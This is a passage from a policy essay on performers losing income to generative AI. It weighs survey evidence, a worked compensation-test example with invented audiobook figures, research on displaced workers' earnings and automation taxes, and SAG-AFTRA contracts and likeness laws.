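Some performers lost income in 2021 after OnlyFans announced that it would ban sexually explicit content, a decision it later reversed. One creator told Fortune (2021) that subscribers had left thinking they were punishing the company, when "it was just us who got hurt". She thought that the biggest creators could absorb the loss. According to the article, online sex work had helped people like Juliet, one of the creators it covers, survive uncertain times. AI did not cause these losses, but a creator whose subscribers left for an AI-generated character would have the same bills to pay.

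These accounts support the claim that losing income makes performers poorer. It could plausibly also make them less safe, because a performer who is behind on rent may accept a booking or client she would otherwise refuse, but this needs more evidence. A performers' organisation could test it by asking members whose income fell what work they took next and whether they had turned down similar work before.

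Removing the performer doesn't remove harms that come from the images. Brandon Robinson, a gender studies scholar, told Global Voices' *AI porn isn't regulated* (2026) that endless customisation can make trans women seem like objects to adjust to one's tastes. Lori Watson, a professor at Washington University, objects in The Week's *Will AI porn transform adult entertainment* to sexbots that deliver whatever acts a user orders, because ethical sex doesn't work that way. Performers can refuse requests that a generator would usually fulfil, so generated pornography may be worse on these points than the kind it replaces.

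The exploitation argument is therefore a reason to improve or end bad working conditions, but not to ignore what happens to the people who worked in them. It is probably a reason to help them more, since someone who leaves an exploitative job with no savings may have to accept another one.

### What surveys show about public attitudes

In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) found that people reacted differently to the same job losses depending on the cause. They showed 5,685 Americans a news story about a garment plant. In six versions, the plant was closing and 900 jobs were at risk, and only the reason for the closure differed. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no closure. Each person then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial help, or restrict clothing imports.

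| What the story gave as the cause | Share who chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 9% |
| Management mistakes | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Lower demand | 15% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia, with a sentence on poor labour standards | 29% |

People were twice as likely to want import restrictions when the jobs went to Cambodia as when they went to machines, although the workers' losses were the same. Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that people care about how a loss happens as well as how large it is. That would conflict with the consistency argument, but the conflict is smaller than the figures suggest. Import restrictions can discourage outsourcing but can't stop a factory from installing machines, so some people may have chosen them for outsourcing because they suited that problem better.

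The share who wanted the government to do nothing is a better measure of concern. It was 19% in the control group and fell in every version with a closure, by 6 points when managers were to blame and by 13 points when the work went to Cambodia. So most people wanted the government to act whatever the cause, and the gap between causes was much smaller than it looks in the table. Financial help was the most popular choice, at about 70% in the control group and 69% on average across the closures.

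The sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks in the summer of 2018, and it was younger and better educated than the population. A more serious limit here is that every version was about a garment plant, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have felt differently about an animation studio or an adult website.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. For about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better performance made no difference. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article republished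 by a Shanghai university, adds artists, athletes and funeral directors to this group. It also notes that Friis and Riley didn't ask people about automating their own jobs.

This doesn't by itself support special treatment for artists, because Friis and Riley asked whether AI should do a job, not whether the people who lose it deserve help. Someone can want a human priest for the sake of the congregation and still think a cashier who loses her job needs help just as much. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a set of seminar slides on the study, quotes some of the statements that respondents rated, including one that they would feel betrayed if they discovered AI was doing the job. Like arguments about the value of culture, that complaint concerns the customer, not the worker's income.

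The 12% figure also depends on the size of the survey. Each person rated ten occupations, so each occupation got only about 25 ratings. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as off-limits if the whole 95% interval for its average score was above 4, the middle of a seven-point scale. If ratings typically varied by about 1.7 points, the average had to be at least about 4.7. With more respondents, some occupations now classed as ambiguous would probably become off-limits, and others acceptable. The study also can't show what people think about adult performers, because the government's list of occupations has no separate entry for them.

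People also seem to judge tasks rather than whole occupations. When Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals, a marketing worker accepted using AI to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster. A question about "artists" does not capture that difference.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient, with no industry specified, scored 3.68, slightly below the middle. In another survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which asked American workers about their own tasks, one respondent volunteered that they would not use AI to "replace artists". Such remarks suggest that some people see artists as a special case,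 but they don't show how common that view is.

Researchers could test the consistency argument directly by combining the two designs. They could use the story of 900 jobs lost to automation, randomly vary whether the employer is a garment plant, a translation agency, a dubbing studio or an adult video company, and ask what the government should do for the workers. Groups of about 800, as in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, would reliably detect differences of 6 or 7 points in support for financial help. Even a large difference would only show what people think, and researchers would still need to test the reasons behind it.

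### A test for any two trades

Readers can test those reasons with what philosophers call a bare-difference argument. Räsänen traces its best-known use to the philosopher James Rachels, who in 1975 compared two cases that were alike in every respect but one. Whether people judge the two cases differently shows whether that one difference matters to them on its own. For displacement, the test has five steps.

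1. Write down the loss, including the income lost, how long it will last and what the worker can earn elsewhere.
2. Change the industry and keep everything else fixed, including the cause of the loss and the strength of the evidence.
3. Decide again what the worker deserves. If the answer changes, write down the reason.
4. Look for a case where that reason applies to a trade you care less about, or doesn't apply to one you care more about, and check whether you still follow it.
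5. If the reason concerns the size of the loss, go back to the first step and correct the figures for both workers. If it concerns another wrong or another value, deal with that separately. If no reason is left, give both workers the same answer.

Suppose a dubbing actor has lost $15,000 of her $40,000 income because a distributor switched to synthetic voices. A legislator wants to help her, but feels less inclined to act when imagining the same loss for the translator who adapted the dialogue. The legislator first attributes the difference to the software having cloned the actor's voice, then imagines a synthetic voice that copies nobody. If the actor still seems to deserve more help than the translator, cloning doesn't explain the difference.

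The legislator may favour the actor because acting is an art. To test this, the legislator can suppose that the actor dubbed safety videos and the translator worked on poetry. If the legislator still favours the actor, the reason may be only that actors are easier to picture. If the preference switches to the translator, the legislator cares about culture, and should ask whether a programme for displaced workers is a good way to support it. The legislator could repeat the exercise with an adult creator to test whether the preference relies on a claim about harm, then check that claim against a stunt performer with the same loss.

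Räsänen cites critics of the method. One difficulty is that a feature can matter in some combinations and not in others. Räsänen's own subject is an example. He argues that people can't consistently accept online sex work and also judge pornographic fakes to be worse than other fakes, because either sex is special or it isn't. The philosopher Fiona Woollard has answered a similar argument by saying that a lack of consent changes what the act is, not just whether it is permissible. In the same way, a cloned voice might matter little when it reads a bus timetable and a great deal when it takes over the actor's best-known character. It is therefore worth running the test on several pairs of workers before relying on the result, including at least one pair with a trade that the person running it would rather not defend.

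## When workers' losses to new technology justify a policy response

A legislator who treats every trade alike still has to decide whether a loss calls for public action. Governments can't repay everyone who loses income, because businesses lose customers to competitors every day. But few people think a worker should always bear the full cost of a change that benefits everyone else. Economists usually begin by asking whether the change leaves society richer overall.

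### The compensation test

In the late 1930s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for judging changes that help some people and hurt others. Under this compensation test, also known as the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 narrators each record 100 hours a year at $200 an hour, so buyers pay $2 million for 10,000 hours. AI then supplies recordings at their production cost of $20 an hour, and sales rise to 30,000 hours. Demand is linear, so each $9 cut in price sells another 1,000 hours.

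Buyers save $180 on each of the 10,000 hours they would have bought anyway, or $1.8 million. They also buy 20,000 extra hours. The gain on each extra hour ranges from $1, for a buyer who would have paid $21, to $179, for a buyer who would have paid $199. The average is $90, which adds another $1.8 million and brings buyers' total gain to $3.6 million.

The narrators lose all $2 million in fees but earn $1.2 million in other work, for a net loss of $0.8 million, or $8,000 each. Buyers could fully compensate them and still be $2.8 million better off, so the change passes the test.

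The test doesn't require buyers to actually pay the narrators. It also counts every dollar equally, although losing $8,000 hurts someone who earns $20,000 far more than it hurts someone who earns $200,000.

In this market, repaying narrators would cost little. A $30 charge on each generated hour would raise the price to $50 and cut sales to about 26,700 hours. It would bring in $0.8 million, enough to repay every narrator, and buyers would still gain $2.75 million. The only net loss would be about $50,000 of benefit from the hours buyers no longer bought.

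Compensating workers for their losses is harder in practice because governments can't easily tell who lost what. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017, revised 2020), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro show that everyone could benefit from new technology if the government could charge each type of worker a different fixed tax. But tax authorities see people's incomes, and a narrator's low income doesn't show whether technology displaced them. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), Costinot and Werning conclude that technological progress is still welcome when a government has only limited ways to share the gains. This applies to a government that sets its taxes well, which real governments may not do.

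### What can reverse the result

The table changes the example in several ways. The figures are millions of dollars a year.

| Change to the example | Buyers | AI seller | Narrators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.60 | 0 | −0.80 | +2.80 |
| The price stays at $200 | 0 | +1.80 | −0.80 | +1.00 |
| The price stays at $200 and AI costs $130 an hour | 0 | +0.70 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| A generated hour is worth $130 less to buyers | +0.64 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.16 |
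| AI costs and sells for $100 an hour, and narrators find no other work | +1.56 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.44 |

If the price doesn't fall, the seller keeps the savings and buyers gain nothing. The change still passes the test, since the seller could compensate the narrators for their losses. It fails only if AI costs more than $120 an hour, including the time people spend checking and correcting the recordings. But if the seller and its profits are abroad, a government that counts only its own citizens could see a loss even when AI costs less than that.

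Lower quality affects buyers like a higher price. If a generated hour sells for $20 but is worth $130 less to buyers than a human recording, they are in effect paying $150. They still gain a little, but not enough to cover the narrators' losses. Buyers can end up worse off if the seller hides that the voice is synthetic, or if human recordings disappear from the market.

Long unemployment wouldn't reverse the result in the original example, because buyers gain $3.6 million and the narrators' fees were only $2 million. It can change the result when AI saves less money. At $100 an hour, the change passes the test only if the narrators find other work. The $1.2 million may overstate what workers as a group recover, if the narrators take some of it from other performers.

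The three negative totals depend on narrators losing the work instead of cutting their fees. A narrator who can earn $120 an hour elsewhere would do better to record for $125 than to lose the booking, and buyers would gain what the narrator gave up. Fees can't fall this way if a union minimum keeps them at $200 or a publisher moves its whole catalogue to software without asking for a lower price.

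Unpaid use of the narrators' recordings is different, because paying for it would mostly move money from buyers to narrators. If the AI company had trained its software on their recordings, a licence fee of $30 an hour would have the same effect as the charge described above. The total would become negative only if the narrators would have refused to license their recordings for less than $2.8 million a year on top of their lost income. Unpaid use mainly gives the narrators a claim against the company, whether or not the public owes them help.

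### How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

The least certain number in the example is what the narrators earn afterwards. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which used administrative records to follow Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986. It compared them with workers who kept their jobs, as in a difference-in-differences study.

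Workers who lost their jobs when an employer cut its workforce by more than 30% were still earning about 25% less than expected six years later. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. People who left employers that weren't shrinking much saw their earnings recover within three to five years.

Other findings in the 1992 working paper by Jacobson and colleagues are also relevant to performers' claims. Earnings began to fall about three years before the job ended, so a study that used only the last year as its baseline would have missed nearly half the loss. Factory workers who left manufacturing earned 38% less than expected, while those who found another manufacturing job earned about 20% less. Workers in the Pittsburgh region, where unemployment was high, lost $700 more each quarter than those around Philadelphia. But even if the whole state had been as prosperous as Philadelphia,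 the average loss would have been only about 30% smaller.

These estimates leave out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so they miss some of the worst cases. They also come from a deep recession, when technology was only one of many causes of job loss.

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) try to isolate technology's effect on earnings after job loss. They used the skills employers listed in online job ads to measure how much each occupation had changed, and they attribute 45% of the fall in earnings to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker doesn't have, so the worker moves to an occupation that still values the old skills but pays less.

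*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studied Dutch workers whose employers invested in automation. Over five years, these workers lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings, mostly because they worked fewer days. Older workers and those at smaller firms lost more. The paper found no such loss when employers invested in computers. An earlier version, *Automatic Reaction*, found that benefits offset only part of the loss.

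The Pennsylvania loss, at 25% a year, adds up to 125% of a year's earnings over five years, about 14 times the Dutch figure. The Pennsylvania figure covers only workers who had lost long-held jobs, while the Dutch average covers everyone already working at a firm that automated, and most of them probably kept their jobs. If the whole Dutch loss had fallen on one worker in ten, each would have lost 90% of a year's earnings. The average loss across an occupation can therefore be small even when a few people have severe losses.

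Neither figure applies directly to performers. Pennsylvania workers who found similar jobs elsewhere still lost about a fifth of their earnings, which suggests that part of their pay depended on something specific to the old employer. A narrator who has recorded one publisher's series for ten years may have a similar advantage to lose, while an extra hired by the day probably has less.

### Reasons to act

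The most fully developed economic argument for a policy response is that displaced workers often can't borrow. Suppose a narrator's income falls from $40,000 to $20,000 for two years and then recovers to $35,000. With a loan she could spread the loss over ten years, but few banks lend to people who have just lost their work, so she has to cut her spending most in the two years when her income is lowest.

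Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that companies then automate too fast. Suppose a company can borrow at 5% and the narrator pays 25% on a credit card. To the company, $1,000 this year is worth $1,050 next year, but to her it is worth $1,250. The company decides how quickly to automate without considering how much she needs the money now. Slowing down in the early years could therefore help her more than it costs the company. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that some delay is justified even for a government that doesn't care about inequality.

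The argument fits many performers, because they already earn little and those who freelance often can't claim unemployment insurance. But it justifies delaying the technology only while workers are moving to other jobs, and only if the government can't get enough money to them directly.

Fairness is a separate reason for a policy response, because thousands of buyers share the gain in the example while 100 people bear the loss. Arnet adds that companies may keep the savings instead of passing them on to customers or staff, and that greater inequality could outweigh a net gain if it shuts people out of politics. This last point is more plausible for a technology that affects much of the economy than for one that affects 100 narrators.

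Workers may also have a claim to support if they had legitimate expectations of continued work. A narrator who spent ten years building a career before convincing synthetic voices existed couldn't have planned for them, unlike one who started in 2025. Rebelo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, the government gives more support to workers who chose their occupation in the past and can't change it, and less to later entrants, because generous support would encourage more people to enter a shrinking trade. Customers never promised to keep buying, so the claim based on expectations is strongest when a contract or a government created them, as with residuals or a pension.

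Weak bargaining power can make workers' losses larger than the technology alone would. A narrator's fee for a one-time licence, for instance, may be low because narrators can't bargain together, rather than because their voices are worth little. According to Arnet, the Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that allows AI but prevents studios from reducing writers to editing generated scripts. Performers who negotiate alone have no comparable way to win such terms.

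Finally, people who expect to bear all the losses from a technology have good reason to resist it, as the Luddites did. Rebelo and colleagues argue in VoxEU that earlier changes were often slow enough for older workers to keep their jobs while their children adapted, whereas fast automation can hit people in the middle of their careers. Helping those who lose might therefore reduce resistance and protect the gains for everyone else. But used alone, this argument favours groups that can cause disruption. A union that can stop film production would get help before translators who work alone, even if the translators had lost more.

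### Reasons not to act

Every price change leaves some people worse off. If listeners moved from audiobooks to podcasts, narrators could lose the same $0.8 million without any AI. Few people propose compensating workers whenever customers' tastes change, and doing so would weaken workers' incentive to leave shrinking trades. This is a good argument against compensating every loss in full, but a weaker one against insurance for unusually large losses, which governments already provide to many employees who lose their jobs.

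Blocking a technology to protect workers can also cost buyers far more than it saves the workers. In the example, a ban on generated narration would save the narrators $0.8 million and cost buyers $3.6 million, or $4.50 for every dollar saved. Some of those buyers may be poorer than the narrators. The 20,000 extra hours go to people who wouldn't pay $200 for a recording, and they might include self-publishing authors and charities that record for blind readers. That makes a ban a poor way to help the narrators, but it isn't a reason to give them nothing, since a $30 charge would repay them at a small fraction of the cost.

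A third objection is that it is arbitrary to help people according to what caused their loss. A narrator displaced by AI and one whose publisher went bankrupt both still have to pay rent. Proving the cause is also expensive. If checking each claim cost $3,000, the government would spend $300,000 checking 100 narrators' claims to distribute $800,000. Jacobson and colleagues found that long-serving workers lost similar shares of their earnings in manufacturing and elsewhere, which also supports help that doesn't depend on the cause or the industry. The cause still matters for deciding who should pay. If a company used narrators' recordings without permission, the company should compensate them, not taxpayers.

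Companies and established workers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. A large AI company can afford licensing requirements that would bankrupt a small competitor. Established performers could define "professional" so that newcomers don't qualify, even though newcomers depend most on the small jobs that AI replaces first. Legislators can reduce this risk by keeping the rules simple and setting an end date for them.

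Existing rules already influence how much companies automate, so doing nothing isn't neutral. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that American taxes favour automation over labour. Ending such an advantage would remove a subsidy, which is easier to justify than a new tax on one technology.

These objections are strong against bans and permanent support for a single trade, but much weaker against temporary help for workers whose losses are large and uninsured.

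### What models of automation taxes find

A tax on automation would slow its spread and raise money. Economists usually advise against taxing the machines and materials that companies use, because such taxes make companies produce things in more expensive ways. They recommend taxing what people earn or buy instead, a rule that comes from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees.

The rule can fail when a government sees only people's incomes. Rebelo and colleagues divide workers into routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. If the government supports routine workers generously as their pay falls, the better-paid non-routine workers can cut their hours until they earn as little and collect the support too. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap, which makes this less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more.

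Costinot and Werning (2023), the published version of their study, relies on fewer assumptions about how companies produce things. It starts from evidence on how robots changed wages at different income levels. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that some of this evidence came from a study of American workers from 1990 to 2007, which found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. The table lists the recommended taxes from the three models.

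| Study | Reason for a tax | Best rate | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older routine workers can't change occupation | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in the decades from 2018, 2028 and 2038, then zero | People choose an occupation once, and the government keeps to its plan |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen pay gaps | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | Wage effects resemble those of past robots, and income taxes stay as they are |
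| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% after ten years and near zero by year 25 | Workers change jobs slowly, and the government can't give them enough cash |

The taxes are small, and two of the three end within a few decades. Costinot and Werning find that their tax may also fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects pay less. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation takes 22 years to get halfway with the tax, rather than 16. Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other current workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Giving the workers whose jobs are automated the same benefit in cash would take about $20,000 each on average.

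Taxes of this size would do almost nothing for the narrators. A 5% tax would add $1 to the price of a $20 AI recording, which would still be far cheaper than a $200 human one. It would raise about $30,000 a year, against the narrators' loss of $800,000. The same tax matters more for a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker. If a machine does $100 of work for $80, a 5% tax adds $4 and removes a fifth of the saving. Generative AI is so much cheaper than a performer that only a very high tax could slow its spread. Any tax would help performers mainly through the money it raised.

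### Recent research on AI

Studies from 2026 that focus on AI disagree about whether to tax it. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy of cognitive and manual workers. As long as cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the gap by lowering their relative pay, and the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI. Once AI has pushed cognitive pay so low that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the best policy is to tax it. Some Hengdian actors have turned to delivering food, but the model concerns the whole economy, so one trade can't show that the economy has reached that point. The model also gives no tax rate, and it assumes that nobody can change from one type of worker to the other.

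*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the case for a large tax on automation on the grounds that displaced workers are also customers. Suppose a company pays a worker $100 for a task and saves $70 by switching to AI that costs $30. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of this and the others lose $31.50. Each company therefore automates more than is good for all of them together. The right tax in this example is $31.50 a task, which equals the loss the company imposes on the others.

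The argument for the tax depends on how much of their income workers spend on their own industry's products. Actors spend very little of theirs on micro-dramas. If the share were 1% instead of half, the industry would lose 70 cents in sales per task, and the tax would be less than that. The argument therefore applies to AI displacing workers across the economy and does little to justify a tax for one small occupation. Its basic version assumes that wages are fixed and that the companies' owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that relaxing these assumptions doesn't remove the problem.

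In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) oppose taxing robots and computing power in the near term because such taxes would discourage investment. They would instead tax AI services when consumers buy them, along with profits above what companies need to justify investing, such as monopoly profits. A government would then tax the audiobook a listener buys but not the voice software the publisher uses. Their main concern is how governments will raise money as wages shrink, not how to help particular workers. Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

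The tax would also be hard to define. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of possible AI taxes, cites scholars who doubt that governments can define, administer and justify robot taxes. Deciding which software to tax would be especially hard for performers' work, because the same product may both remove background noise and generate a whole performance.

Growth from AI may not automatically pay for help for workers who lose income. European governments mostly tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so their revenue grows more slowly than the economy when AI shifts income from workers to owners. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled this for the 27 European Union countries in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their main scenario, AI raises output by 12%, but deficits grow by nearly 1% of value added if public services expand to meet demand. If governments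 keep services at their current level, deficits shrink by 1.5%. The model leaves out unemployment, so it doesn't include the cost of supporting people who lose their work.

### A checklist for any claim

A large, lasting and uninsured loss is a strong reason to help, even if nobody did anything wrong. A small or brief loss usually isn't, unless someone used the workers' recordings or likenesses without paying. Five questions cover the relevant facts, and the narrators' example shows how to answer them.

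1. How much has each worker lost, after counting other earnings? Each narrator lost $8,000, or 40% of what narration used to pay. The group's total of $0.8 million would be the same if ten people had lost $80,000 each, but the case for helping them would be much stronger.
2. How long will the loss last? One bad year may call for a loan or a short-term benefit. If earnings haven't recovered after three years, the Pennsylvania evidence suggests that they may never fully recover.
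3. What insurance do the workers already have? This includes savings, unemployment insurance, union funds and other work. The $8,000 already allows for other work, so a narrator with no savings or benefits has to absorb all of it.
4. Who gains, and did they use anything that belonged to the workers? If the price falls to $20, buyers gain $3.6 million. If it stays at $200, the seller gains $1.8 million. If the seller trained its software on the narrators' recordings, it should pay before taxpayers do.
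5. What would it cost to act? A $30 charge wastes about $50,000 a year in lost sales, while a ban leaves society $2.8 million a year worse off. The cost of checking claims comes on top of the charge, and if it exceeds what the narrators would receive, a general benefit for anyone whose income has fallen sharply would be a better use of the money.

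## Choosing a policy response and checking whom it reaches

Unions, legislators and regulators have responded to displacement by AI in several ways. Nobody has measured how much income these responses have restored to performers, but readers can check what each one requires of companies and which performers it covers. Four useful test cases are a union film actor in Los Angeles, a non-union audiobook narrator, an adult creator who sells subscriptions, and an extra in Hengdian.

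### The film and television contract

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, said in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI (Fortune, 2026). His job gives him a reason to say so, but he is right about the speed. Actors won rules on digital replicas by striking in 2023 and improved them in 2026, while a federal bill on the same subject, first proposed in 2023, still hasn't passed.

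The 2023 contract requires a producer to get a performer's consent before making a replica, describe how the production will use it, and pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. A producer also can't use replicas of extras to avoid hiring the minimum number of union extras. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces parts of the union's summary, describes the changes in the new deal.

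| What the producer does | Rule from 2023 | Rule from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same protections as for a scan |
| Uses a replica that the performer already had | Consent and benefit contributions, but no minimum pay | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
| Uses a replica to dub the performer into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
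| Casts a synthetic performer in a human role | Tell the union and bargain | Also show "significant additional value", or risk damages |

An American actor who supplies a replica for a film now earns a daily minimum of $1,283, far more than the 500 yuan Dai Zongqi was offered for a year's use of her face. The new rule on dubbing gives a veto to the actor whose voice the producer copies, but nothing to the dubbing actor in Madrid or Berlin who would otherwise have recorded the part.

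The rule on synthetic performers is weaker than the rules on replicas. Producers promise only that they have no plans to give human roles to synthetics that don't add significant value, and they must show that a synthetic adds more than a replica of a real actor would. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not define "significant additional value". If they can't agree on a case, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will put producers off. That is plausible for a studio with stages booked and a crew waiting, but no producer has yet tested it.

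The contract defines a synthetic performer as one that looks like a real person, resembles nobody identifiable and is not "voiced by a natural person". The rule therefore appears not to apply when a producer generates a character's face and body but hires a voice actor to speak the lines, even though an on-screen actor has lost the part.

Micro-dramas, where American actors will probably lose work first, get the least protection. If the studios begin making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms, and if the talks fail it may publish advice for actors who negotiate alone. Until then, a studio that makes one can negotiate rates freely.

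A producer that sells recorded performances to an outside company to train a public AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal. The producer doesn't need the actors' consent, and these duties don't cover a studio that trains its own system.

Members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) puts turnout at about 19%, so roughly 17% of eligible members voted yes and under 2% voted no. In 2023, when AI was the most disputed part of the deal, 78% of those voting approved it on a turnout of about 38%, so about 8% of eligible members voted no. Opposition has clearly shrunk, but most members didn't vote, so the result is weak evidence of whether they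 think the AI rules are strong enough.

### The fee on synthetic performers

Before the 2026 talks, the union was expected to ask that producers who used a synthetic performer pay a compensation fund as much as a union actor would have earned. People in Hollywood called this the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios refused because they weren't yet using synthetic performers and didn't want rules for a hypothetical case. The weaker arbitration process replaced the proposed fee.

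A fee like this would mainly discourage producers whose savings come from not paying actors. It would have done little in Hengdian, where casts are paid little. Even with a whole cast's pay of 20,000 yuan added, a 200,000-yuan AI series would cost less than half as much as a typical live shoot.

Advertising already has a version of the fee. Under the 2025 commercials contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer in a commercial alongside at least one human principal pays one and a half session fees (DLA Piper, 2025). The producer also pays pension and health contributions on that amount and on the further fees a human would have earned each time the commercial ran. SAG-AFTRA says the deal will "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers".

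The formula does this only for commercials that run very little. Suppose a session fee is $800 and contributions are 23.5%, the rate in the new contract. The table leaves out the cost of generating the performer.

| Commercial | Cost of a human | Cost of a synthetic performer |
|---|---|---|
| Session fee only | $988 | $1,482 |
| Session fee and $8,000 in use fees | $10,868 | $3,362 |

A synthetic performer becomes cheaper than a real one once use fees pass about $490, because the producer pays contributions on those fees but not the fees themselves. In a national campaign that runs for months, the synthetic performer costs less than a third as much. A replica of a real performer offers no such saving, since the producer owes one and a half session fees plus every use fee. In the commercials that pay best, the contract therefore protects performers well against replicas of themselves but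 much less well against synthetic performers.

### Games, animation and voice licences

SAG-AFTRA's video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and then approved a new agreement with about 95% in favour. It requires consent for digital replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, minimum pay rose by 15.17% immediately and will rise by 3% three more times by November 2027, for a total of about 26%. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* lists annual rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% in film actors' three-year 2023 contract, which also compound to 15.17%.

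A less noticed rule, which may matter more for measuring displacement, requires the employer to report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performers' pay. An actor who suspects that a studio cloned her voice for pick-ups could check the report. A union that collected these reports could also count how many sessions replicas had replaced, which no survey of voice actors has done. The reports won't show characters that a studio gave a wholly synthetic voice from the start.

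SAG-AFTRA members approved two television animation contracts on 29 October 2026. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports the vote as 94.5% to 5.05%, which doesn't add up to 100%, so one of the figures is slightly wrong. The contracts raise pay by 12.6% over four years, the same as four yearly rises of 3%, and strengthen the AI protections. Their terms apply from 1 July 2026.

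For voice work outside those contracts, the union has tried approving some AI companies and boycotting others. SAG-AFTRA has approved Ethovox, Cissy Jones's company, which accepted the union's terms on consent, pay and control for performers who license their voices for a general voice model. SAG-AFTRA's *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* forbids members to license replicas of their voices for audiobooks, or to let a company train an AI system on their voices for that purpose, unless the company has signed a union agreement. Members who break the order may face discipline.

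One-time licences create a problem for narrators as a group, because each has reason to sign if others might. The order addresses this by giving members some assurance that other members will refuse. But it doesn't bind non-members, and a publisher needs only one pleasant voice. The boycott can set a price for well-known union narrators, whose names sell books, though it probably can't keep synthetic narration off the market.

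### Laws on voice and likeness

A performer without a union contract depends on likeness law, which gives people some control over commercial use of their voice and image. In the United States this has mostly been state law. Tennessee extended its protection to voices, including simulated ones, in 2024. California and New York have since made a replica clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica, and was signed by a performer without a lawyer or a union. Lehrman and Sage relied on older New York law in their case against Lovo.

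The states' power to go further is in dispute. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. NAVA (2025) opposed it, arguing that performers were already losing jobs and couldn't wait for Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone in the country a right to authorise replicas of their voice and appearance. Under the text that senators introduced in May 2026, a licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years, and would have to be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of the uses. A narrator could no longer sell the permanent right to generate her voice for a single payment. But a company could keep using anything it had made under the licence after it ended,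 so a publisher could generate audiobooks of its whole back catalogue in year nine.

The limits on licences don't apply where a union contract already covers replicas. Unions can therefore negotiate different terms, and the quality of those terms matters more.

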